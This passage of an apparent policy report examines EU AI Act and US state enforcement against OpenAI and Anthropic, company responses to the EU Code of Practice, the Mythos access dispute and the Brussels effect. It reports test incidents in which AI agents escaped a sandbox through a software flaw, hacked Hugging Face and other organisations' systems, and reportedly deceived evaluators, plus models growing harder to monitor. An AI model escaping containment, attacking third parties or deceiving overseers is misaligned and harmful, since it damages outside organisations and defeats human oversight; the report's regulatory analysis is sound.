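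OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have been among the companies that did not get a formal request in the August round, even though their models had just broken into other organisations' systems. An informal exchange could still have covered the same questions, but the companies would not have risked a fine for a misleading answer.

The Commission's tone hardened after more incidents became public. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

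### OpenAI and Anthropic in October

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, the growing difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that help to improve AI. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She gave a shorter list in Dublin on 14 October: security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She named no companies in that speech.

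Virkkunen had already told the German press agency dpa in an interview that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), published on 12 October. She also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their requests in early October, not August. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) gives October as the date, and the reported reason for the requests also suggests the later date. According to the Euronews account that Constantin summarises, both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The office therefore used its formal power only after trying cooperation.

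The Commission's questions went well beyond what had happened in the tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a company answers that it has tightened its test environments, the Commission can later hold it to that written statement.

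On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research. That theory would raise the same dispute over the Act's exclusion for research and testing.

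In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, three organisations that work on AI policy, called on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. A more basic weakness is that providers report their own compute and test results, so the letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check these claims independently. Without that capacity, the AI Office will often be able to check a company's answers only against each other.

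### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Commission's closest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) against large online platforms. The DSA's duties began to apply to the first of these platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent X its first formal request for information about seven weeks later and opened proceedings against the company on 18 December, 115 days after the duties began to apply. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed.

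| Step | DSA | AI Act, GPAI rules |
|---|---|---|
| First formal request | About 7 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| First formal proceedings | 115 days | None after 124 days |
| First fine | More than 27 months | None yet |

The AI Office began asking questions sooner than the DSA team had, and by 4 December it was only nine days behind the DSA's schedule for a first case. If proceedings open in December or January, the gap will be about two months at most, so it is too early to call the office slow by the Commission's own standards. The office had the advantage that GPAI providers had owed their duties for a year before its powers began. But the DSA team had more staff, and Christoph notes that the team could draw on years of experience with EU competition law.

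The delay between opening a case and imposing a fine is more worrying. At the DSA's pace, the first fine under the GPAI rules would come in about November 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models involved in the 2026 incidents several times by then. A fine could still punish the company and deter others, but it would come too late to make those models safer. To make them safer in time, the Commission would have to use requests for measures, binding commitments or interim orders, which do not depend on a fine.

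Christoph argues that the early DSA cases changed platforms' behaviour before any fine, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. The same could happen with AI developers. The Commission's question about how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their practices may have encouraged changes, although the companies also had their own strong reasons to stop their models from attacking other businesses.

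### What the state attorneys general did

State attorneys general responded quickly to the Hugging Face hack, and the first to act together came from states without a frontier AI law. On 3 August, Brenna Bird of Iowa led a letter to OpenAI signed by 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Alabama.

The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kinds of tests that had led to the hack until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The last demand went further than anything the EU has publicly asked for. In October a Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase.

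The letter did not compel OpenAI to do anything. It cited the law broadly, saying only that OpenAI might have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Its most useful effect may have been to put OpenAI on notice to keep its records, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks serious trouble in any later lawsuit.

Alabama went further three weeks later, on 24 August, the same day the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI for all potentially relevant documents, data and information about the hack. Attorney General Steve Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Alabama may have formally demanded OpenAI's records of the hack several weeks before Brussels did.

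| Official response | Days after OpenAI disclosed its role |
|---|---|
| Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | 10 |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | 13 |
| California's emergency office says the hack was not reportable | 20 |
| Alabama's subpoena | 34 |
| Press reports Virkkunen's confirmation of a formal EU request to OpenAI | 83 |

Other state actions were unrelated to the hack. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over consumer protection, product liability and the safety and reliability of its products, according to State AG Report's *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach*. A subpoena from 42 states also dates from June, before the hack.

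On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reported that they accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In their complaints, they allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence.

### Why consumer protection law did most of the work

Most of these actions relied on consumer protection law. Alabama's subpoena and Florida's lawsuit both cite it expressly, and the 15-state letter names it alongside privacy law. The eight-state suit mainly alleges that a company misled buyers about its product's safety, which is a typical consumer protection claim. At most one state in the 42-state subpoena could have relied on SB 53, and none could have relied on the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force.

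The pattern partly reflects which states had laws to use. Alabama and Iowa had no frontier statute for their attorneys general to enforce, so these cases are little evidence of whether California's would have worked. California is a better test, and its emergency office decided that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable. The state's Attorney General could still argue that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, but his office has disclosed little. When it received the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

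An investigation by California's Attorney General could also lead to a case that does not allege a breach of SB 53. He enforces the state's Unfair Competition Law and can rely on the safety commitments OpenAI made during its 2025 restructuring.

SB 53 would also have been little help in the lawsuits about ChatGPT. Its ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its own framework, so it would not reach a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers unless the company made that promise in its framework. These suits would probably have had to rely on consumer protection law even if all eight states had copied California's statute.

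Consumer protection law applies less clearly to the hack. It mainly covers how a business treats the people who buy or use its products, but OpenAI did not sell the test to anyone in Alabama, and the main victim, Hugging Face, is another company. Marshall would probably have to show that OpenAI had misled its customers about how safely it develops its models, or persuade a court that careless testing was an unfair practice towards the public. The case is plausible enough to justify a subpoena but would be much harder to win at trial.

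SB 53 could make such cases easier, because prosecutors in any state can read the safety frameworks that developers publish under it. If a company promises secure test environments in its framework and doesn't provide them, an attorney general in another state could cite the promise as a deceptive statement. The company would reply that ordinary customers never read the framework and did not rely on it. Whether that defence worked would depend on the state, since some consumer laws do not require proof that anyone relied on a false claim.

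### Who can investigate a frontier developer best

The AI Office has far more technical expertise than the state bodies appear to have. Its safety unit and Scientific Panel include people who evaluate frontier models professionally. California's incident reports go to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It announced its view of the Hugging Face hack before outside researchers published their evidence of deception. A better-equipped office might have waited for that evidence or looked for it.

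Regulators' access to models differs even more. The Commission can demand a model's weights and a copy of the model that lacks the usual safeguards. SB 53 doesn't let California's officials test a model, and the RAISE Act doesn't expressly give New York's new office that power. An attorney general who sues can ask the court to order disclosure, and might hire experts to examine a model under the court's supervision. That could take years, and the developer would fight hard to keep its weights out of the case.

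The states are better placed than the Commission to get documents and witnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, as are many of the engineers who ran the tests, so California's Attorney General can subpoena documents and question people under oath in the same state. Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, might need help from a California court if OpenAI resisted his subpoena. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not let the Commission search a company's offices, even in Europe, so it depends on written answers, access to the model and the threat of a fine.

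A lawsuit can also make evidence public, which the AI Office's work usually does not. If one of the state cases reaches trial, internal emails and test records may come out in court. The Commission keeps material containing trade secrets confidential, and the public may learn little until the Commission publishes a decision. Researchers and legislators elsewhere could therefore learn more from a state case than from a stronger investigation in Brussels.

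All of these enforcers face political pressure. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the United States on trade. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Most state attorneys general are elected, which makes them independent of their governors but gives them an incentive to pursue cases that attract attention. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI did so less than two weeks after the company admitted its role, when the hack was still in the news.

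New York's office will be the closest American equivalent of the AI Office once the RAISE Act takes effect. The largest developers will fund it, so it should be able to hire specialists without competing for money in the state budget, whereas the AI Office has to compete for money in the EU budget. But only a few companies will share the cost, and each will have a reason to argue that the office is too large.

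## How American developers responded to the EU rules

Companies can sign the Code of Practice at any time, but the European Commission asked existing providers to do so before 1 August 2025, the day before the GPAI duties began. Most of the large American developers signed the whole Code, but xAI signed only one chapter and Meta refused to sign.

### The companies that signed everything

OpenAI said in mid-July, before Anthropic or Google announced their decisions, that it would sign the EU Code of Practice if the AI Board approved the text. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI's announcement, said that signing "reinforces" many safety measures the company had already pioneered, such as the Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and the system cards it issues with major models.

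Much of the announcement concerned business. OpenAI called EU countries some of its top markets and launched a European expansion in data centres, schools and public services. It had already applied to join consortiums for the EU's AI Gigafactories, a programme of very large computing centres. A company that wants European governments as customers and partners has a commercial reason to sign the Code, whatever it thinks of the rules.

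Anthropic followed later that month. It wrote that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. The company had revised that policy several times in less than two years as it learned from applying it, and its main request was that the EU's rules be able to change in the same way.

Google was less enthusiastic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final text was better than the first draft but that the Act and the Code could still slow AI in Europe. It was worried about departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

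Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign the Code once it had read the documents, and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to the text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all signed. The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce lets them regularly discuss the Code's meaning with the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

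### xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter on 31 July 2025. It said that part of the Code promoted AI safety, but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as reported in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta had refused the whole Code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to Kroet (2025), he objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that he also argued the Code would slow AI in Europe and hurt European companies.

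The objection about scope has some merit, since the Code's requirement for outside evaluation does not appear in Article 55. The objection about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that has not signed the Code is even less certain what will satisfy the Commission. Some European companies shared Meta's wider concerns. Mistral AI was among those that asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, but it signed the Code after the Commission declined.

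Signing the Code would probably have required more new work from Meta than from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Code would also have required Meta to address loss of control and harmful manipulation.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that none of these positions had changed by the time enforcement began. In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories still left out Meta and included xAI for one chapter only.

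Meta did accept a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, in the summer of 2026, as De Biase reported on 1 August in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026). OpenAI had backed the same code in June, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). That code helps companies meet the Act's separate transparency rules and does not cover systemic risk. Meta's decision suggests that it objects to the contents of the GPAI Code rather than to voluntary EU codes in general.

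### One framework for Brussels and Sacramento

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote specifically to meet the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The document is both the company's frontier framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. Some passages clearly come from one law or the other.

| Passage in OpenAI's framework | Where it comes from |
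|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation as a category of risk | EU Code |
| Check every six months whether to update a model report | EU Code |
| Plan to correct any departure from the Code | EU Code |
| Harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 |
| Risk that a model used internally gets around oversight | SB 53 |
| Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | SB 53 |

The first row is the best evidence that the Code had an effect. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, it announced that it would sign the Code, which makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI's new framework covered the subject again in 2026. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, although it presented the change as a result of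 its own research.

OpenAI's framework, however, has no tiers for manipulation, though it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office may contain the missing tiers, but if it doesn't, OpenAI will have to explain the omission. OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek help from independent evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires them.

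The new document also changed which of OpenAI's promises California can enforce. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, it based the accusation on the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now says the Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices the law doesn't require. If OpenAI broke one of those additional promises today, it could argue that it had not broken its SB 53 framework. Anthropic similarly published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

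Even the cautious document contains promises that could matter. In a list of security measures, OpenAI wrote that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that its models run in isolated environments with limited outside connections. Weeks later, agents used a software flaw to escape the test that led to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could reply that it did sandbox the models, even though the sandbox had a flaw. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local, and could examine whether that answer is good enough.

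Another passage, which could affect fines, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and makes the Irish company's board responsible for overseeing their risks for EU purposes. Because EU fines depend on the provider's turnover, OpenAI might argue that only the Irish company's revenue counts. The Commission would probably answer that, as in EU competition law, a parent and the subsidiaries it controls form a single undertaking.

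Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company's work fits the EU rules. Most of the safety practices it lists predate the Code, including testing before release, system cards and the use of outside experts to attack its models. The newer items include the Frontier Governance Framework and a programme to give OpenAI's most advanced security models to European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The statement does not mention the copyright policy or the summary of training content that Article 53 requires. OpenAI may well have both, but the omission fits a wider pattern of developers saying much less about training data than about safety.

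### Products that came late to Europe

American companies have often released AI products later in Europe than at home. The best-known delays had little to do with the AI Act, though executives sometimes blame European regulation in general.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Planned launch in June 2023 postponed by a month | Privacy: Ireland's regulator wanted more information |
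| Meta AI assistant | Paused in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 | Privacy: Ireland's regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Held back in June 2024; reached iPhones in April 2025 | Competition: Apple cited the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from July 2024 | Meta cited "unpredictable" regulation; Axios reported that the problem was privacy law |
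| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, over two months after the US launch | OpenAI named no specific law |

The duties on GPAI providers did not apply until August 2025, after every launch in the table. A company could have held a product back in anticipation, but Google, Meta and Apple were dealing with laws already in force. The General Data Protection Regulation limits how companies use personal data, and the Digital Markets Act makes the largest platforms open some of their features to competitors. Weakening the AI Act would not have removed either obstacle.

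Meta's Llama models are the hardest to classify. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that gave companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. The original policy was reportedly a response to privacy law, but such a licence could also help Meta argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market and so had no duties under the AI Act.

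Google's complaint about slower approvals suggests how the AI Act might delay a release. The assessments and reports that the Code requires before release could delay a signatory by weeks. But no release has to wait for the Commission's approval, so a developer that blames the EU rules for a much longer delay should be able to name the step that caused it.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

Europe's most serious dispute with an American developer in 2026 concerned Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Anthropic gave access to about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and later to British financial institutions, according to The Next Web. It wanted important software repaired before similar models became widely available. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports, but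 no EU body could.

The Commission began talks with Anthropic soon after the announcement and met the company four or five times. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined in early May to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 May that her office's talks had not secured access. She noted that Anthropic would come under the office's enforcement powers in August. Because the company had signed the Code, she hoped it would take every precaution before any general release.

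George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic had not offered the Commission access to its own cyber model. OpenAI said it wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Osborne as saying that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

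The offer was also good marketing for OpenAI, which had a rival security programme, Daybreak, and could present itself as the more cooperative supplier while Anthropic was under pressure. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed OpenAI's approach but avoided criticising Anthropic, saying only that the two discussions were "at different stages". He also warned that once the AI Office had its powers, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

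Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, and in June Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the parties still had to agree on security arrangements. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

The US Department of Commerce then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), some early users, including the technology company Cisco, kept access to a preview version, but the order cut off ENISA. ENISA probably lost an offer of access rather than access it already had. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted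 in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The department had lifted the restrictions by the time Anthropic appeared before a parliamentary committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. He said that Anthropic's technology had brought "additional geopolitical complexity" and that the company was working with the US government on a more predictable system for customers abroad. He also welcomed Anthropic's "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the committee, was not persuaded and told Politico that the company "doesn't care about Europe", according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

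Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA finally had access to Mythos 5, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and said OpenAI had given the agency its latest models earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency did not yet have access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

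The AI Act's part in this outcome is hard to measure. ENISA got access 39 days after the AI Office's powers began, and Anthropic knew that the Commission could soon demand it. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before those powers began. The American order explains some of the delay that followed, though not the eight weeks between the July hearing and the September announcement.

In June, the think tank CEPS (2026) argued that if the EU has to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure, it is "queuing" for the technology rather than shaping it. That was a fair criticism in the spring, before the Commission could compel anyone. It applies less well to the AI Office after August, because the Commission can now fine developers that refuse a demand for access.

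ENISA wanted to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in European systems, but the Act gives it no right to a model for that purpose. The AI Office can evaluate models under the Act only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. A model that nobody in the EU can use may also not count as being on the EU market, so the AI Office may find it hardest to demand access to the most restricted models.

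### Using one law to argue about another

In August 2025, a month after announcing that it would sign the Code, OpenAI cited the Code in a letter to Governor Newsom about California's pending legislation. OpenAI proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU Code or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with the relevant federal agency. OpenAI presented this as a way to avoid conflicting state rules and duplicate paperwork.

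The Code is stricter than SB 53 on testing, safeguards and security, so the proposal was not simply an attempt to escape regulation. But California would have lost public disclosure about safety, which is the main thing SB 53 provides. Its Attorney General might also have been unable to punish a signatory that broke its promises. The Commission could not fine one either from January to August 2026, so during those months there might have been no regulator able to penalize such a company under either law.

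The legislature did not adopt the idea, and developers get no credit under SB 53 for signing the EU Code. OpenAI's 2026 framework has since weakened the argument about duplication, because it covers both laws in about 20 pages.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington. As with the EU Code, it said the rules matched what it already did. Its support was consistent and also served its interests, since a developer has to change less than competitors with weaker policies when a law is modelled on its own.

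OpenAI has changed its position on state law the most. Its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 the company wanted compliance with the EU rules to count as compliance in California. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, it publicly called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. The company was then facing investigations and demands for its records, so supporting tougher rules also helped its reputation. Whether it backs mandatory outside audits would be a good test of its sincerity.

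Developers have also kept lobbying in Brussels since signing. Google promised to be "an active voice" for an approach that favours innovation. OpenAI has called for simpler compliance for European start-ups. This would also benefit OpenAI, since many of them build on its models.

### Why most of them signed

One explanation is that the Code required them to change little. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that it built on what they already did, and the compliance measures OpenAI listed in July 2026 were mostly older practices. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, said when the final text appeared that model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He was arguing that they should therefore keep their commitments, but his remark also suggests that the companies had helped to make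 those commitments acceptable.

The companies' statements are weak evidence that the Code matched their existing standards, because saying so makes a developer look better. Some of the Code's requirements were also new to them. The Code requires giving a regulator an unredacted report with sample test results, which is different from publishing a system card. OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation only months after it dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. Meta's refusal to sign is hard to explain if the Code added no burden.

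The opposite explanation is that the companies signed the Code because they had no real choice. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). This is too strong, since Meta has gone more than a year without signing and has faced no public penalty. But companies that don't sign are still bound by the rules, and the think tank interface expected the Code to be the practical choice for most providers because those that didn't sign might face closer scrutiny.

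The most plausible account combines the two. Any company that wanted to sell in Europe had to comply with the Act somehow, and the Code was the easiest way to do so for developers that already had safety teams and published frameworks. This also explains why xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the copyright provisions, and why Google's list of worries began with copyright and did not include safety testing as such. Signing the safety chapter is therefore good evidence that American developers accept the AI Act as binding, but not that it made them much safer.

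How the AI Office treats Meta will affect whether the signatories still find the Code worthwhile. If it accepts less outside testing or weaker security from Meta than the Code requires, the signatories will bear compliance costs that a competitor avoids, and Google or xAI could reasonably ask for the same terms as Meta.

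## Whether European rules change what developers do elsewhere

OpenAI wrote a single safety framework for the EU and California, so a European rule can end up in a document that also covers models used in America. EU rules have spread abroad before, most famously on data privacy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The EU adopts strict standards for its own market, and companies and governments elsewhere follow them without being legally required to. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, an account of Bradford's article, explains that the rules spread through markets rather than treaties or threats of sanctions.

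The effect of EU rules abroad is "de facto" when companies apply the rules to what they sell in other countries, and "de jure" when other legislatures copy them. The de facto effect begins only when an American developer changes its conduct outside Europe, since obeying the AI Act in France is just following the law there.

### When one version is cheaper than two

A company that stays in Europe can follow an EU rule worldwide or only in Europe. It has a reason to follow the rule worldwide when the cost of doing so outside Europe, such as lost sales or slower releases, is less than the cost of maintaining a separate version for Europe.

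Suppose that applying an EU rule on training data worldwide would cost a developer $40 million in other markets. To avoid that cost, the developer would have to train a second model. Training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes about 126 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, which costs about $250 million at $2 per chip-hour. Using the same training data everywhere would therefore be cheaper. If the rule instead concerned a product feature that the developer could switch off in Europe for $1 million, the developer would keep the feature elsewhere.

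### Bradford's five conditions

The EU meets the first of Bradford's conditions, market size. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code of Practice, it cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Developers would collect only part of that sum, but few would give up the EU market to avoid some testing and documentation requirements.

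The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. It has the legal powers, but the AI Office's safety unit is small and the Commission has not yet fined a general-purpose AI provider.

An EU rule adds nothing if a company already faces an equally strict one at home. The Code calls for more testing, outside evaluation and security than the state laws do, while California and New York require more public disclosure about safety. Any Brussels effect on American developers should therefore appear mainly in how they test and protect their models.

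Bradford's fourth condition is that the targets of a rule cannot easily move. A developer cannot move its European customers to another country the way an investor can move money to escape a financial rule. Relocating its headquarters would not exempt it either, since the AI Act applies wherever the provider is based. But a developer can keep a model off the European market or use it only in-house, so the condition holds least well for the most advanced unreleased models.

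The last condition is that dividing the conduct by region is costly. This varies a great deal from one EU duty to another.

| What the EU rules affect | Can a developer confine the change to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Only by training a second model |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly; the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Security of the weights | Hardly; a thief needs only one copy, wherever it is |
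| Features, filters and launch dates | Yes, usually at low cost |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes; other governments don't receive them |

Meta used its Llama 4 licence to exclude companies based in the EU, without having to train different models. A developer could likewise test a model once, discover a problem and add a filter only for European users. Users elsewhere would still benefit from what the developer had learned, but would not have the filter.

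The conditions therefore favour a Brussels effect on training, testing and security. But a European rule requiring a test does not change what a developer does if it already runs that test for its own reasons.

### The forecast of 2022

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which applied Bradford's theory to the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They tentatively expected both forms of the effect for parts of the law. They were most confident about "high-risk" AI products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, because redesigning a product for one region can require changes early in its development.

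That proposal contained no special duties for what are now called GPAI models. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that legislators might add some, and legislators later did. The two also thought developers might build general models to EU standards so that other companies' products based on them would comply by default.

The predictions about the high-risk rules are still untested because the EU has postponed those rules. The forecast that other governments would copy the EU looks too optimistic so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, identifies Peru as the country that has followed the EU's blueprint and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. By contrast, many countries copied the EU's privacy law. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published two months before Siegmann and Anderljung's report, predicted a more limited Brussels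 effect.

Privacy policies also rarely mention the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still used the vocabulary of the EU's privacy law, but only the French company Mistral mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about safety, since the GPAI rules mainly concern other documents.

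*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) argues that the theory of "experimentalist governance" fits the Act better than the Brussels effect does. In this theory, the EU's law is one approach among several, and governments learn from each other as they go. The theory suits frontier AI in one respect, because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are still working out which tests and limits make sense. It does not establish whether a particular company changed its practices because of a particular rule.

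### What changed after the duties began

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the framework versions that five American developers were using in late 2025. Three of these versions, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were older than the EU's duties for general-purpose AI. Evidence of European influence therefore has to come from later changes that match the EU's Code of Practice and have no counterpart in American law.

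The best evidence that European rules change what developers do elsewhere is Anthropic's treatment of harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code covers but SB 53 does not. The SB 53 compliance framework that Anthropic announced in December 2025 covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic added preliminary risk tiers for harmful manipulation, according to the changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026). Its separate voluntary policy still had no threshold for this risk in July 2026, which suggests that the company added the tiers to meet a legal duty.

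In the changelog, Anthropic attributes the wider revision to its changing view of the threats and does not mention the Code. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI also added manipulation to their frameworks, and all three developers made their changes within 11 months of the Code's publication. This is good evidence that the Code influenced which risks they assess, though much weaker evidence that any model became less manipulative.

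xAI's December 2025 framework allowed a model's release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a safety margin for each risk. Zhu quotes both passages, and the new one closely resembles the Code's wording. The new criteria cover more risks but are less precise, and outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit.

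Microsoft offers the clearest case of a company attributing a change to regulation, and the change weakened its commitment. Its original framework promised a discussion of possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 the company changed this to at least every 12 months, saying this aligned the schedule with "regulatory obligations". Both the Code and SB 53 require a yearly review, so either could have led Microsoft to lower its commitment to the legal minimum.

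Zhu also tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. About three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In the revisions that signatories of the Safety and Security chapter published after 2 August 2025, the share was about 73%, by a count from Zhu's results. The Code has not made these documents stricter overall, though it may have raised standards in other ways.

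The count has limits. It treats a small change in wording the same as a dropped promise to pause training, and the 73% excludes new commitments. Some companies, including Anthropic, now keep their legal commitments in a separate document. Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Still, Meta's 2026 revision makes it harder to credit the Code with improving frameworks. Meta refused to sign the Code, yet its revision added 57 commitments, more than any other in the study. The revision also replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the rule for high-risk models.

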